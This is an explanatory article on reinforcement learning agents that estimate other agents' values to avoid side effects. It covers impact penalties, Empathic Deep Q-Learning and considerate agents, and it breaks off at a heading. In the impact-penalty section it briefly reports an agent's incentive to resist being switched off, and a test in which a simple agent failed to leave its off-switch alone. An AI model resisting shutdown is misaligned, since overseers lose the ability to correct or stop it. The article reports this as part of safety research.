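# Reinforcement learning agents that estimate others' values to avoid harming them

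## How a learning agent harms others, and what it means to count their interests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or a simulated figure, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that a human designer writes. Anything the rule leaves out has no influence on what the agent learns to do, and the rule usually leaves out most of the people, animals and machines nearby. Since about 2019, several research groups have tried to fix this by building agents that estimate how well those others are doing and count their losses against the agent's own gains. Most of the experiments take place in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of square cells, and in most experiments only one agent learns. The learning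 agent is the one being trained. The other agent is whoever shares the environment with it, and it normally behaves in a fixed way throughout the training.

### Rewards, values and Q-learning

Researchers usually describe such an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state completely describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether a door is open. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which can be negative. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

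A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The value function V gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows policy π from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all possible random outcomes. A second function, Q(*s*, *a*), gives the same total for an agent that first takes any action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. An agent that has the Q-values of the best possible policy can act well without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

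Q-learning is a method for finding those values from experience, without a model of how the environment works. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s′* is the new state and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the step brings a reward of −1, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 8. With γ = 0.9, the target for the update is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and with η = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway there, to 5.6. During training the agent also takes some actions at random, because otherwise it might never find the better ones.

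In a small gridworld, all these estimates fit in a table. For larger problems, researchers replace the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) extends this design and keeps its two standard parts. The first is a replay memory of past steps, from which training draws random batches. The second is the target network, a copy of the network that supplies the estimates of future value in the correction and changes only at intervals, which makes training more stable.

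### The side-effect problem

These formulas sum only the learning agent's own reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes what can happen when that reward covers only a task. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. An agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and it may cause a major disruption to gain a tiny advantage in its task.

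A side effect, in this sense, is a change that the agent causes and that its reward function neither rewards nor penalises. Amodei and colleagues expected such changes to be bad on average, because the world already reflects human preferences to some degree and a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. They also thought the problem deserved a general remedy, because very different tasks share the same side effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

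They then added a qualification, that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harm that an action does to third parties. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it," they wrote. Later work on others' interests starts from this point. They said a designer would really want an agent that understands all the other agents around it, including humans, and makes sure its actions do not harm their interests. They mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals, as one route to this, but judged that practical systems with a rich enough model of other people were still a long way off.

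Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind that proposal, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually a record of states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. With the inverse method, a robot that sees a neighbour climb over boxes every morning to leave by the front door can infer that the neighbour values using that door. The inference depends on an assumption about how closely people's choices follow what they want, and even then several reward functions may fit the same behaviour.

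### Penalties that protect the agent's own abilities

A designer can avoid modelling other people by penalising the agent for changing its environment, and much of the research in the following years took this approach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty β·*d* from the task reward, where *d* measures how far the present state departs from a baseline state and β sets the penalty's weight. Its measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction, across all states of the environment, in how easily the agent can reach each one from the present state compared with the baseline. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal that the agent does not have but might be given later. Its method,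 attainable utility preservation, penalises an action *a* by how much it changes the agent's Q-values for those goals compared with doing nothing (∅), or $\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|$. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the agent extra reward for its ability to complete a later task drawn at random, which falls if the agent has broken something the task would need.

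Such methods protect other people indirectly. A broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase, whoever holds the goal, so an agent that keeps its own options open will often keep other people's options open too. The effect can be surprisingly strong. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary reward functions at random, with no information about what counts as a side effect, and five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small gridworlds. (The simplest version still failed a test in which the agent should have left its own off-switch alone.)

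The protection fails when the other person's abilities differ from the agent's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a simulated kitchen that one cook uses after another. In one scenario, the first cook's work leaves traces of peanut. Cleaning up takes one step and is enough for a cook without allergies, but a cook with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. An agent that valued only its own future cooking took just the one step, and the allergic cook who came next could not cook at all. In another scenario, a tall agent put the salt back on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. The comparison method in these tests was a simplified version of the future-task bonus, and the researchers built the scenarios to bring out the difference, so the results show that the gap exists but are little evidence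 of how often it would matter. The problem is not specific to kitchens, though, because a measure of what the learning agent can do contains no information about other people's limitations.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to resist being switched off, so it can penalize a change that everybody welcomes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) says that the measure of deviation should distinguish negative side effects from neutral and positive ones. That is hard to do without considering whom the change affects.

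Researchers continue to build on these penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the penalty's weight during operation instead of fixing it beforehand. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which are traps. Penalising harm to an absent team cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

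### Adding the other's value to the reward

The alternative is to measure a loss where it falls. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, did this for symbolic planning, a branch of AI that works from explicit descriptions of actions and their results, and defined negative side effects by what they do to the agency of other agents. In reinforcement learning the corresponding designs vary a good deal in their details but share a general form:

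$$r_{\text{total}} = w\cdot r_{\text{own}} + c\cdot \hat{V}_{\text{other}}$$

The first term is the agent's own reward, multiplied by a weight *w* that designers often set to 1. The second is an estimate of the other agent's value, multiplied by the care weight *c*. If *c* is 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and if *w* is 0, it maximizes only the other agent's estimated value. When there are several other agents, the second term becomes a sum over them.

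Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the care weight a caring coefficient. Bussmann and colleagues instead take a weighted average, with a selfishness parameter β between 0 and 1 on the agent's own value and 1 − β on the other's. For a single choice, this ranks the available actions the same way as an own weight of 1 and a care weight of (1 − β)/β. A selfishness of 0.5 corresponds to a care weight of 1, and a selfishness of 0.8 to a care weight of 0.25.

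A value is already a sum of future rewards, so adding another agent's full value at every step would count the same rewards many times. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add it once, when the learning agent has finished and the others take their turn. For settings where everyone acts at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of *Be Considerate*, instead add the other agent's estimated reward at each step, and these rewards are summed as part of ordinary learning.

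A designer who uses the general form must decide how the agent makes the estimate, how much weight to give it, and what to compare it with.

An agent can estimate another's values through perspective-taking. It models the situation it would face in the other's place and evaluates that situation with its own value function. This is reasonable to the extent that both gain and lose from the same things, and physical injury is a likely example. The agent can also use inverse reinforcement learning, or the designer can supply a list of possible value functions with a probability for each.

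A single care weight treats all others alike, while separate weights let an agent favour some people over others, for good or bad reasons. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also consider counting only the interests of whoever would be worst off, an idea they take from social welfare theory.

How the agent counts the other's value determines whether it has a reason to help or only a reason not to harm. An agent rewarded for the other's value will make an effort to raise it, but one that counts only losses relative to a reference state, such as the initial state, gains nothing by improving on that state.

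Bussmann and colleagues distinguish understanding another agent's situation ("empathy") from changing one's behaviour because of it ("ethics"). In the formula, the estimate belongs to the first and the care weight to the second, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent with a perfect estimate and a care weight of zero will accurately predict the harm it does to others and disregard it. With a negative care weight, it would use the same estimate to hurt them, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with a large care weight and a poor estimate fails because it misjudges others' interests, and raising the care weight cannot be relied on to correct that.

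### A blocked door

Suppose a delivery robot can complete its task by either of two routes. The short route gives the robot a loss of 4 and leaves its cart blocking a neighbour's door, which gives the neighbour a loss of 10. The long route gives the robot a loss of 6 and the neighbour none. The robot assigns its own loss a weight of 1 and estimates the neighbour's loss correctly.

With care weight *c*, the short route scores −4 − 10*c* and the long route scores −6, so the long route is better when *c* exceeds 0.2.

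| Care weight | Score of short route | Score of long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | short |
| 0.1 | −5 | −6 | short |
| 0.2 | −6 | −6 | either |
| 0.5 | −9 | −6 | long |
| 1 | −14 | −6 | long |

At a care weight of 0.1, the robot correctly estimates the neighbour's loss and includes it in the calculation, but still blocks the door. The threshold of 0.2 is the robot's extra loss from avoiding the harm (2) divided by the loss it spares the neighbour (10). The care weight therefore need not be precise when the harm is large and the agent loses little by avoiding it. Every value above 0.2 leads to the same choice here, and the threshold is close to zero in the cases that worried Amodei and colleagues, where an agent does great damage for a tiny advantage.

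The preprint by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues contains a similar example. Two agents in a gridworld each have to make a box in a factory that opens with a single key. If the first agent leaves with the key, it collects a total of −24 and the second, unable to finish, collects −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's total to −25 and raises the second's to −33. The first agent gives up 1 to spare the second 90, so returning the key becomes its best policy once its care weight exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a care weight of 1, its best policy is to wait while the second agent uses the key. Their totals are then −33 and −25, which shifts 8 points of loss from the second agent to the first but leaves the sum at −58.

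Both calculations assume that the two parties' losses are on the same scale, which the mathematics does not guarantee. If different units made the neighbour's loss 20, the robot would change its route at a care weight of 0.1, although nothing about the door or the neighbour had changed. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognise this as an old philosophical problem about comparing one person's welfare with another's. They suggest that a designer might correct for it through the care weights, but concede that suitable values may be hard to find. Each care weight then has to reflect how much the other agent matters and also convert that agent's units into the robot's, and these two factors cannot be separated by looking at the weight alone.

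## Empathic Deep Q-Learning: valuing the other's position by imagining oneself in it

Bussmann and colleagues presented Empathic DQN at an AI safety workshop in Macao in August 2019. An agent using this method estimates the value of another agent's position by imagining itself in that position. In the method's closest forerunner, agents also modeled others on themselves, but they did so to work out what another player wanted.

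### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two-player games between learning agents. Each agent sees the whole board but not the other's goal. The agents cannot communicate, and their rewards depend on both goals, so each has to infer the other's goal from its moves.

Their method, Self Other-Modeling, uses a neural network that takes in the state of the board, the player's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To interpret the other's last move, the player runs the same network with the roles exchanged, entering the other's location as the acting player's and the guessed goal as its own. The output is the probability that the player itself would have made that move if it had held that goal. The player then adjusts the guess,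 but not the network, to make the observed move more probable. It starts each game with all goals weighted equally and, in most of the experiments, makes ten adjustments per step.

In one game, two players gathered coins of three colours on an 8×8 grid, and each player had one colour as its goal. Their shared reward was the square of the number of coins collected in one goal colour, plus the square for the other goal colour, minus the square for the third colour, so collecting the third colour lowered the reward. Players with Self Other-Modeling picked up significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Players trained with three comparison methods picked up about equal numbers of each. Two of those methods predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but their players evidently did not learn from this which coins the partner wanted.

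Across the three games, the players settled on the right goal and kept it until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes. The advantage over the comparison methods was smallest in the game where one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. In that game, each player had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to infer anything about its partner's.

In the remaining game, two players competed for scarce ingredients that both needed for their recipes. Agents using Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of the games against the comparison methods. Agents thus used the same kind of estimate to help a partner in one game and to beat an opponent in another, because the method gives the other player's interests no weight of their own. Raileanu and colleagues also assumed that the other player is just like the agent itself, and left departures from that assumption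 to future work.

### The swapped state and the second network

Bussmann and colleagues kept the idea of an agent imagining itself in another's place, but dropped inferring the other's goals from its behaviour. Their agent finds out where the other is and estimates how good that position would be for itself. They therefore need not assume that the other is a computer program or learns in a particular way, but they must assume that some rewards carry over from one agent to another. For example, if a robot has learned that falling from a height damages it, it has some reason to expect that a fall would damage other bodies too.

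The agent has two networks. One learns the ordinary self-centred values Q. The other, Q_emp, learns a weighted combination of the agent's own value and the other's estimated value, and it is the one that selects actions. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_emp, or occasionally a random one.
2. It receives its reward *r* and observes the new state *s′*.
3. It constructs the swapped state *s′*_emp, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands where it was.
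4. It stores the step, including the swapped state, in the replay memory and draws a random batch of 32 past steps.
5. For each step in the batch, it moves Q towards the ordinary target *y* and Q_emp towards the empathic target *y*_emp.

The two targets are:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')$$

$$y_{\text{emp}}=\beta\,y+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s'_{\text{emp}},a')$$

Q̂ is the target network for Q and changes every 10,000 steps here. β is the selfishness, and β = 1 gives an ordinary DQN.

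Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it survives, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. It can move to a cell above a cat, where a collision would hurt the cat, or keep its distance. The Q-values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Best Q in next state | Ordinary target | Best Q in swapped next state | Empathic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move above the cat | 8 | 8.2 | 3 | 5.45 |
| Keep away | 7 | 7.3 | 7 | 6.80 |

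For the move above the cat, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and the empathic target is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 5.45. An ordinary DQN would make this move, while the empathic agent keeps away. The empathic targets for the two moves are equal at a selfishness of 0.8, and the robot keeps away at any lower setting.

The agent's own part of the target starts with its immediate reward, *r*, but the other's part contains only discounted future value. A harm to the other therefore counts only if it leaves them in a worse position. A blow that caused momentary pain but had no later effect would not change the term.

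Taking the maximum over actions also means that the estimate is for a skilled robot in the other's place, one that takes the best action the learning agent knows of. A cat that wanders at random will not step out of danger as such a robot would, so its real prospects are worse than the estimate. A robot that relies on the estimate will tend to take more risks with the cat than it should.

Both parts of the target also use the self-centred values, Q̂, rather than Q_emp. The agent therefore counts how its present action affects the other, but not the effects of its later actions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that their approach can be seen as maximizing an estimate of both agents' combined rewards, but the formula combines them only one step ahead. This matters when helping takes several steps.

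### The robot and the cat

The first experiment puts a robot in a room with a cat. The robot sees a 5×5 square of cells centred on itself, marked 1 for the robot, −1 for the cat and 0 for the floor. It earns a reward of 1.0 for every step it still works. The cat moves one cell in a random direction or stays put. If the two collide, the one that had been above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves the room. The episode ends when the robot is harmed or after 500 steps.

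Harming the cat brings no reward, but it removes the only danger in the room, so an ordinary learner has an incentive to get rid of the cat.

The empathic robot can learn otherwise because the collision rule applies to both of them. If the robot is directly above the cat, the swapped state shows the robot directly below the cat, a position where the robot has been harmed before. The robot uses the low value it has learned for that position as its estimate of the cat's value. If the cat could never hurt the robot, the robot would have no such experience, and the swap would give it no reason to be careful.

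Bussmann and colleagues compared empathic robots at several levels of selfishness with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that lost 100 points whenever it harmed the cat. In averages over five runs of each method, the less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, and the penalty also reduced harm. However, the penalty works only if a designer has foreseen this particular harm, whereas the empathic robot learns caution from its own injuries.

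The less selfish robots survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. A selfish robot makes the room safe by removing the cat, after which survival takes no skill. A robot that spares the cat must keep avoiding an unpredictable animal for up to 500 steps, which it does badly early in training. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

Bussmann and colleagues' published description of this experiment does not specify what happens to the term for the other's value once the cat has left and the robot has nobody to change places with. They announced a release of their code, which might show how they handled this case.

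The answer could reverse the robot's behaviour. In the example above, suppose the robot can also hit the cat at once. This removes the danger, so the robot's future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, ignoring the limit of 500 steps, and the ordinary target for hitting the cat is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the missing cat's term is zero, the empathic target is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is below the 6.80 for keeping away. If the program instead evaluates the robot in an empty room, the target is 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. If it drops the other's term and gives the robot's own value full weight, the target is 10. Both of these targets exceed 6.80, so the robot does best by hitting the cat.

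The observed fall in harm fits a value of zero better than these alternatives, though it does not prove that the program used zero. Zero works here because every step of survival has positive value. But in a task where each step brings a negative reward, the other's estimated value could be negative, and the agent would then improve its score by making the other disappear.

### Nine batteries

The second experiment is about sharing. A robot and a human, who acts at random, move around a room that contains nine batteries. Each of them gets 1.0 for the first battery they collect, 0.9 for the second, 0.8 for the third, and so on. The robot sees a 5×5 square as before, but the robot and the human now appear as the number of batteries each has collected.

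Bussmann and colleagues measured the fairness of the outcome by comparing the total rewards of the two:

$$\text{Equality}=\frac{2\min(R_{\text{robot}},R_{\text{human}})}{R_{\text{robot}}+R_{\text{human}}}$$

The score is 1 if both have earned the same and 0 if one has earned everything. The next table applies the reward rule and this formula to four possible divisions of the batteries. It contains no experimental results.

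| Robot's batteries | Human's batteries | Robot's reward | Human's reward | Combined reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

A robot that takes all nine batteries gets the most reward for itself but lowers the combined reward by 2 points compared with a near-even split. Because the fairer division also gives a higher total, this room is a favourable test for a method that adds up values.

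The robot collected fewer batteries as its selfishness fell. A selfishness of 0.5 gave the highest equality. At 1.0 the robot took many of the batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary DQN with its reward multiplied by the current equality score.

The diminishing returns explain why equal weights lead to the most equal split. Suppose the robot has four batteries and the human has one, and the next battery is worth 0.6 to the robot and 0.9 to the human. At a selfishness of 0.5, the robot counts these as 0.30 and 0.45, so it does better to leave the battery. If the human has four and the robot has one, the values are swapped and the robot takes it, so equal weights favour whoever has less. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot in this second case counts its own gain as 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the human's as 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45,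 so it leaves the battery to the human, who already has more.

This calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the human will collect the battery. The algorithm makes a similar assumption, since it values the human's position as if a trained robot occupied it. A human who moves at random will get less from the batteries the robot leaves behind. The finding that 0.5 is the fairest setting is therefore specific to this room and this human, and the fairest setting might be different with a much slower or quicker human.

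### Rescues that need a detour

The method's inventors ran both of these experiments. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) later compared Empathic DQN with their own method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. They built six gridworlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1.00 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at each step, with no reward or penalty for what happens to vats or people. It can smash any vat next to it. If it walks into a vat, it is trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn the value of being trapped from experience.

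Four of the gridworlds contained a human trapped in a vat. Empathic DQN did well in the two where the vat was close to the shortest route to the goal, and poorly in the two where a rescue required a detour. One of the successes is weak evidence of empathy, because an agent trained on the task reward alone also freed the human in 98.7% of episodes there by smashing its way along the shortest path. In the other, the task-reward agent freed the human in only 0.3% of episodes, so the term that values the other's position probably caused Empathic DQN's rescues.

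Tong and colleagues concluded that the method's capacity for empathy is not strong enough. If they implemented the empathic target as published, its formula suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose the robot is five steps from the vat. Whether it moves towards the vat or away from it, the human is still trapped one step later, so the swapped state is about equally bad either way. The term for the other's value therefore favours neither direction, and the term for the robot's own value favours the direct route to the goal. The robot can change the human's position within a single step only when it is next to the vat and can smash it. A robot that happens to pass the vat will free the human, but one that would have to go out of its way has no incentive to do so. Raising the weight on the other's value would not help much, because the weight multiplies a difference of roughly zero.

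The same limit applies to harms that build up over several steps. The agent detects the harm only at the step that makes the other's position worse, and by then its alternatives may be worse or no longer available.

Empathic DQN also smashed vats that stood in its way. This is not a failure by the method's own standard, because an empty vat has no position in which the robot could imagine itself. It confirms that an agent that considers others' interests is penalised for damaging objects only if someone's estimated value depends on them. Bussmann and colleagues expected this when they proposed their method as a complement to general penalties on side effects.

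### What the swap requires

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the procedure for changing places instead of having the agent learn it. The procedure locates the other agent, exchanges the two positions and generates what the learning agent would see from its new position. This is simple in a gridworld that stores every object's coordinates, but much harder for a robot with a camera. Bussmann and colleagues suggested using object detection to find the other agents and a learned model of the environment to generate the swapped view. Later researchers have trained agents to do parts of this themselves.

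The procedure also uses information the robot does not have, because it constructs the swapped state even when the other is outside the robot's field of view. The researchers acknowledge that this "requires omniscience". It matters less in the cat's room. If the cat is too far away for the robot to see, the robot is also outside the 5×5 square around the cat, and the imagined view contains little besides empty floor. In the battery room, the imagined view may include batteries close to the human that the robot has never seen. A robot limited to its own observations would have to guess whether the human has plenty of batteries within reach or none.

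Even a perfectly constructed view is useful only if the agent can evaluate it. A neural network outputs a number for any input, even a situation unlike any in its training. If the robot has never been in a position like the cat's, the number may be meaningless, and nothing in the algorithm marks it as unreliable. Bussmann and colleagues propose giving the agent extra reward for seeking states that resemble the swapped ones it has stored, so that it gains experience of the other's situation. For harmful situations, this means the robot has to get hurt to learn what to spare others. That is acceptable in simulation, but expensive with a physical robot and impossible for harms that no robot can suffer, such as an allergic reaction.

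More experience cannot correct the assumption of shared tastes, because the experience would still be the robot's own. A robot values a wall socket because it can recharge there, but a cat has no use for one. An empathic robot might therefore leave the socket free for the cat while blocking the way to a food bowl, which has no value to the robot. People's tastes also differ, and Bussmann and colleagues mention that two people may disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) regard the assumption of a shared value function as the method's key limitation, and they infer the other's rewards from its behaviour instead.

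Bussmann and colleagues discuss some partial remedies. The reward could be labelled to distinguish physical harm from task success, so that the agent would project only the harm part onto a wide range of other agents. The other agent could also signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the learning agent could discover where its projection fails. They thought such feedback was probably necessary to get beyond a literal version of their rule.

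The published algorithm also considers only one other agent, the closest. An obvious extension is to average the estimates for everyone present. Taking the minimum instead would make the agent most concerned for whoever is worst off, which Bussmann and colleagues compare to a form of utilitarianism that gives priority to suffering. In either case, the designer has to decide how to handle people entering or leaving the agent's view, since the average or minimum may jump even though nobody's situation has changed.

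### The golden, silver and platinum rules

Bussmann and colleagues modelled their method on the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." In their version, the agent projects its own desires onto the other and tries to honour them. It uses the swapped state to make this projection, and the weight 1 − β determines how much it gives up to honour those desires. Bussmann and colleagues also discuss two related rules as alternative designs.

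The silver rule is the negative version of the golden rule: "Do not do unto others as you would not have them do unto you." Bussmann and colleagues suggest approximating it by projecting only the agent's negative rewards onto others. The agent would then try to avoid hurting others but would have no reason to do them favours. This seems to suit a designer who wants a robot to stay out of people's way. It also avoids some errors about tastes, because the robot would no longer project its positive reward from sockets onto the cat.

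However, the silver rule, applied literally, would have no effect in either experiment. The robot in the cat's room never receives a negative reward. It earns 1.0 for each step and stops earning when it comes to harm, so it experiences injury only as the loss of future rewards. The batteries also bring only positive rewards. An agent that projected only negative rewards would estimate the cat's loss as zero and go back to removing the cat. The designer could fix this by giving injury an explicit negative reward. Whether the silver rule protects anyone therefore depends on the robot's own reward function, particularly on which outcomes the designer scored as zero.

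The platinum rule, "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them," uses the other's standards instead of the agent's. It gives the right answer about the socket and the food bowl, but the robot cannot learn the other's preferences by imagining itself in the other's position, because it would still judge that position by its own preferences. Bussmann and colleagues expected that a designer would have to combine Empathic Deep Q-Learning with inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or reward modelling, which uses people's feedback to train a model of what they want. They also suggested that the agent could rely on its own values when it first meets an unfamiliar kind of agent.

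## The considerate agent: rewarding what others can still achieve

To follow the platinum rule, an agent needs a measure of how good a situation is for someone else by that person's own standards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assumed that a designer could supply it. Their learning agent receives a list of value functions that other people might have, with a probability for each. When it finishes its task, it receives a reward that depends on how well the others can do from there. The agent doesn't evaluate situations as if it were in another person's place, so the others can differ from it in body, skill and taste. The method was released as a preprint in 2021 and presented at a conference on multiagent systems in 2022.

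### One agent finishes before the others start

The learning agent acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, which it cannot leave and which brings no further reward. The others then act, following fixed policies, and the designer can neither train them nor induce them to cooperate. The researchers' usual example is a kitchen that university students share. In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that most of the world is not divided so neatly into turns, but a household robot that operates while the residents are out comes reasonably close.

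Before the last step, the agent receives only its own reward, multiplied by the weight *w*. On the step that takes it into a terminal state *s′*, it also receives a score *F* for the situation it leaves behind:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases} w\, r_{\text{own}}(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ w\, r_{\text{own}}(s,a,s')+\gamma\, c\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

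Here *c* is the care weight, and the factor γ appears because the others start one step later. The score combines a finite set of possible value functions *V* with their probabilities P(*V*). Six equally probable functions could represent six people who will each use the room, or one person whose goal the designer cannot identify, and the formula treats both cases alike. A value function can also average over the circumstances in which the next person arrives.

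This design avoids two weaknesses of Empathic DQN. Because the score for others is part of the reward, Q-learning passes its effect back to earlier actions, which gives the agent a reason to make a detour of many steps for someone else's benefit. The value functions can also describe what a person will achieve with their own habits and abilities, whereas Empathic DQN estimates what a skilled robot would achieve in their place.

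However, the score depends only on the final state. A robot that blocks a neighbour's door for an hour and moves away just before it finishes is not penalised, unless the final state contains some trace of the delay.

### Three ways to score the final state

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define *F* in three ways:

$$F_{\text{expected}}(s')=\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{worst}}(s')=\min_{V:\,P(V)>0}V(s')$$

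$$F_{\text{loss}}(s')=\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

The expected version averages over the possible value functions. The worst-case version considers only functions with nonzero probability and uses the one that gives the final state the lowest value. The loss version compares each value with the value of the initial state *s*₀ and counts the lower one, so the score falls when a person ends up worse off but does not rise when they end up better off.

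The three versions can lead to three different actions. Suppose a robot has finished with a ladder that Ann, Ben and Cleo will each want later. Each person loses 1 for every step they take to reach the ladder, and their value functions are equally probable. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Where the robot leaves the ladder | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Expected | Worst case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
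| Where it was at the start | −6 | −6 | −2 | −4.67 | −6 | **−4.67** |
| Next to Ann and Ben | −1 | −1 | −9 | **−3.67** | −9 | −7.00 |
| Halfway between all three | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4.00 | **−4** | −5.33 |

Under the expected version, the robot puts the ladder next to Ann and Ben, because their gain of 10 steps outweighs Cleo's loss of 7. Under the worst-case version, it puts the ladder halfway. Under the loss version, it leaves the ladder where it was, because either move would leave Cleo worse off and the robot isn't rewarded for Ann and Ben's gain.

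The worst-case version guards against rare disasters but ignores their probability. If a value function gives the lowest value, it counts as much at a probability of one in a million as it would if it were certain. The worst-case version also fails completely if one possible user is worse off than everyone else and equally badly off whatever the robot does. The score is then the same for every final state, which gives the robot no incentive to consider anyone.

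The loss version comes closest to the idea of avoiding side effects, but the preprint warns that an agent using it might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. The formula allows this when the harm and the good count toward the same value function. For example, a robot could break Ann's chair and leave her an equally valuable gift, which would keep her value at its initial level. If the designer has merged several people into one value function, which the method permits, the robot could also make up for a harm to Ann with a favour to Ben.

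### Separate weights, and the person who is worst off

None of these versions identifies individuals. To treat people differently, the researchers number the agents, with the learning agent as number 1, and give each agent *i* its own care weight *cᵢ* and its own list of possible value functions:

$$F(s')=\sum_i c_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

This expression replaces the product *cF* in the reward. The sum includes the learning agent, which may use the same room again.

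The preprint also gives a formula for the person who would be worst off, in which a minimum over agents replaces the outer sum:

$$\min_i\; c_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

The worst-off version differs from the worst-case version in how it handles uncertainty. Suppose Ann's value is −2 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, while Ben's is certainly −10. The worst-case version uses Ann's unlikely −50. The worst-off version first averages Ann's two values, which gives −6.8, and then uses Ben's −10 because it is lower.

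Multiplying by the care weights inside the minimum can do the opposite of what a designer intends. A larger weight lowers a negative value, making it more likely to determine the score, but raises a positive value, making it less likely to. If Ann's value is 5 and Ben's is 8, the score depends on Ann. If the designer then triples Ann's weight to express greater concern for her, her number becomes 15 and the score depends on Ben. The problem did not arise in the researchers' gridworlds, where each step gives a reward of −1 and values are negative.

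### Four kitchens

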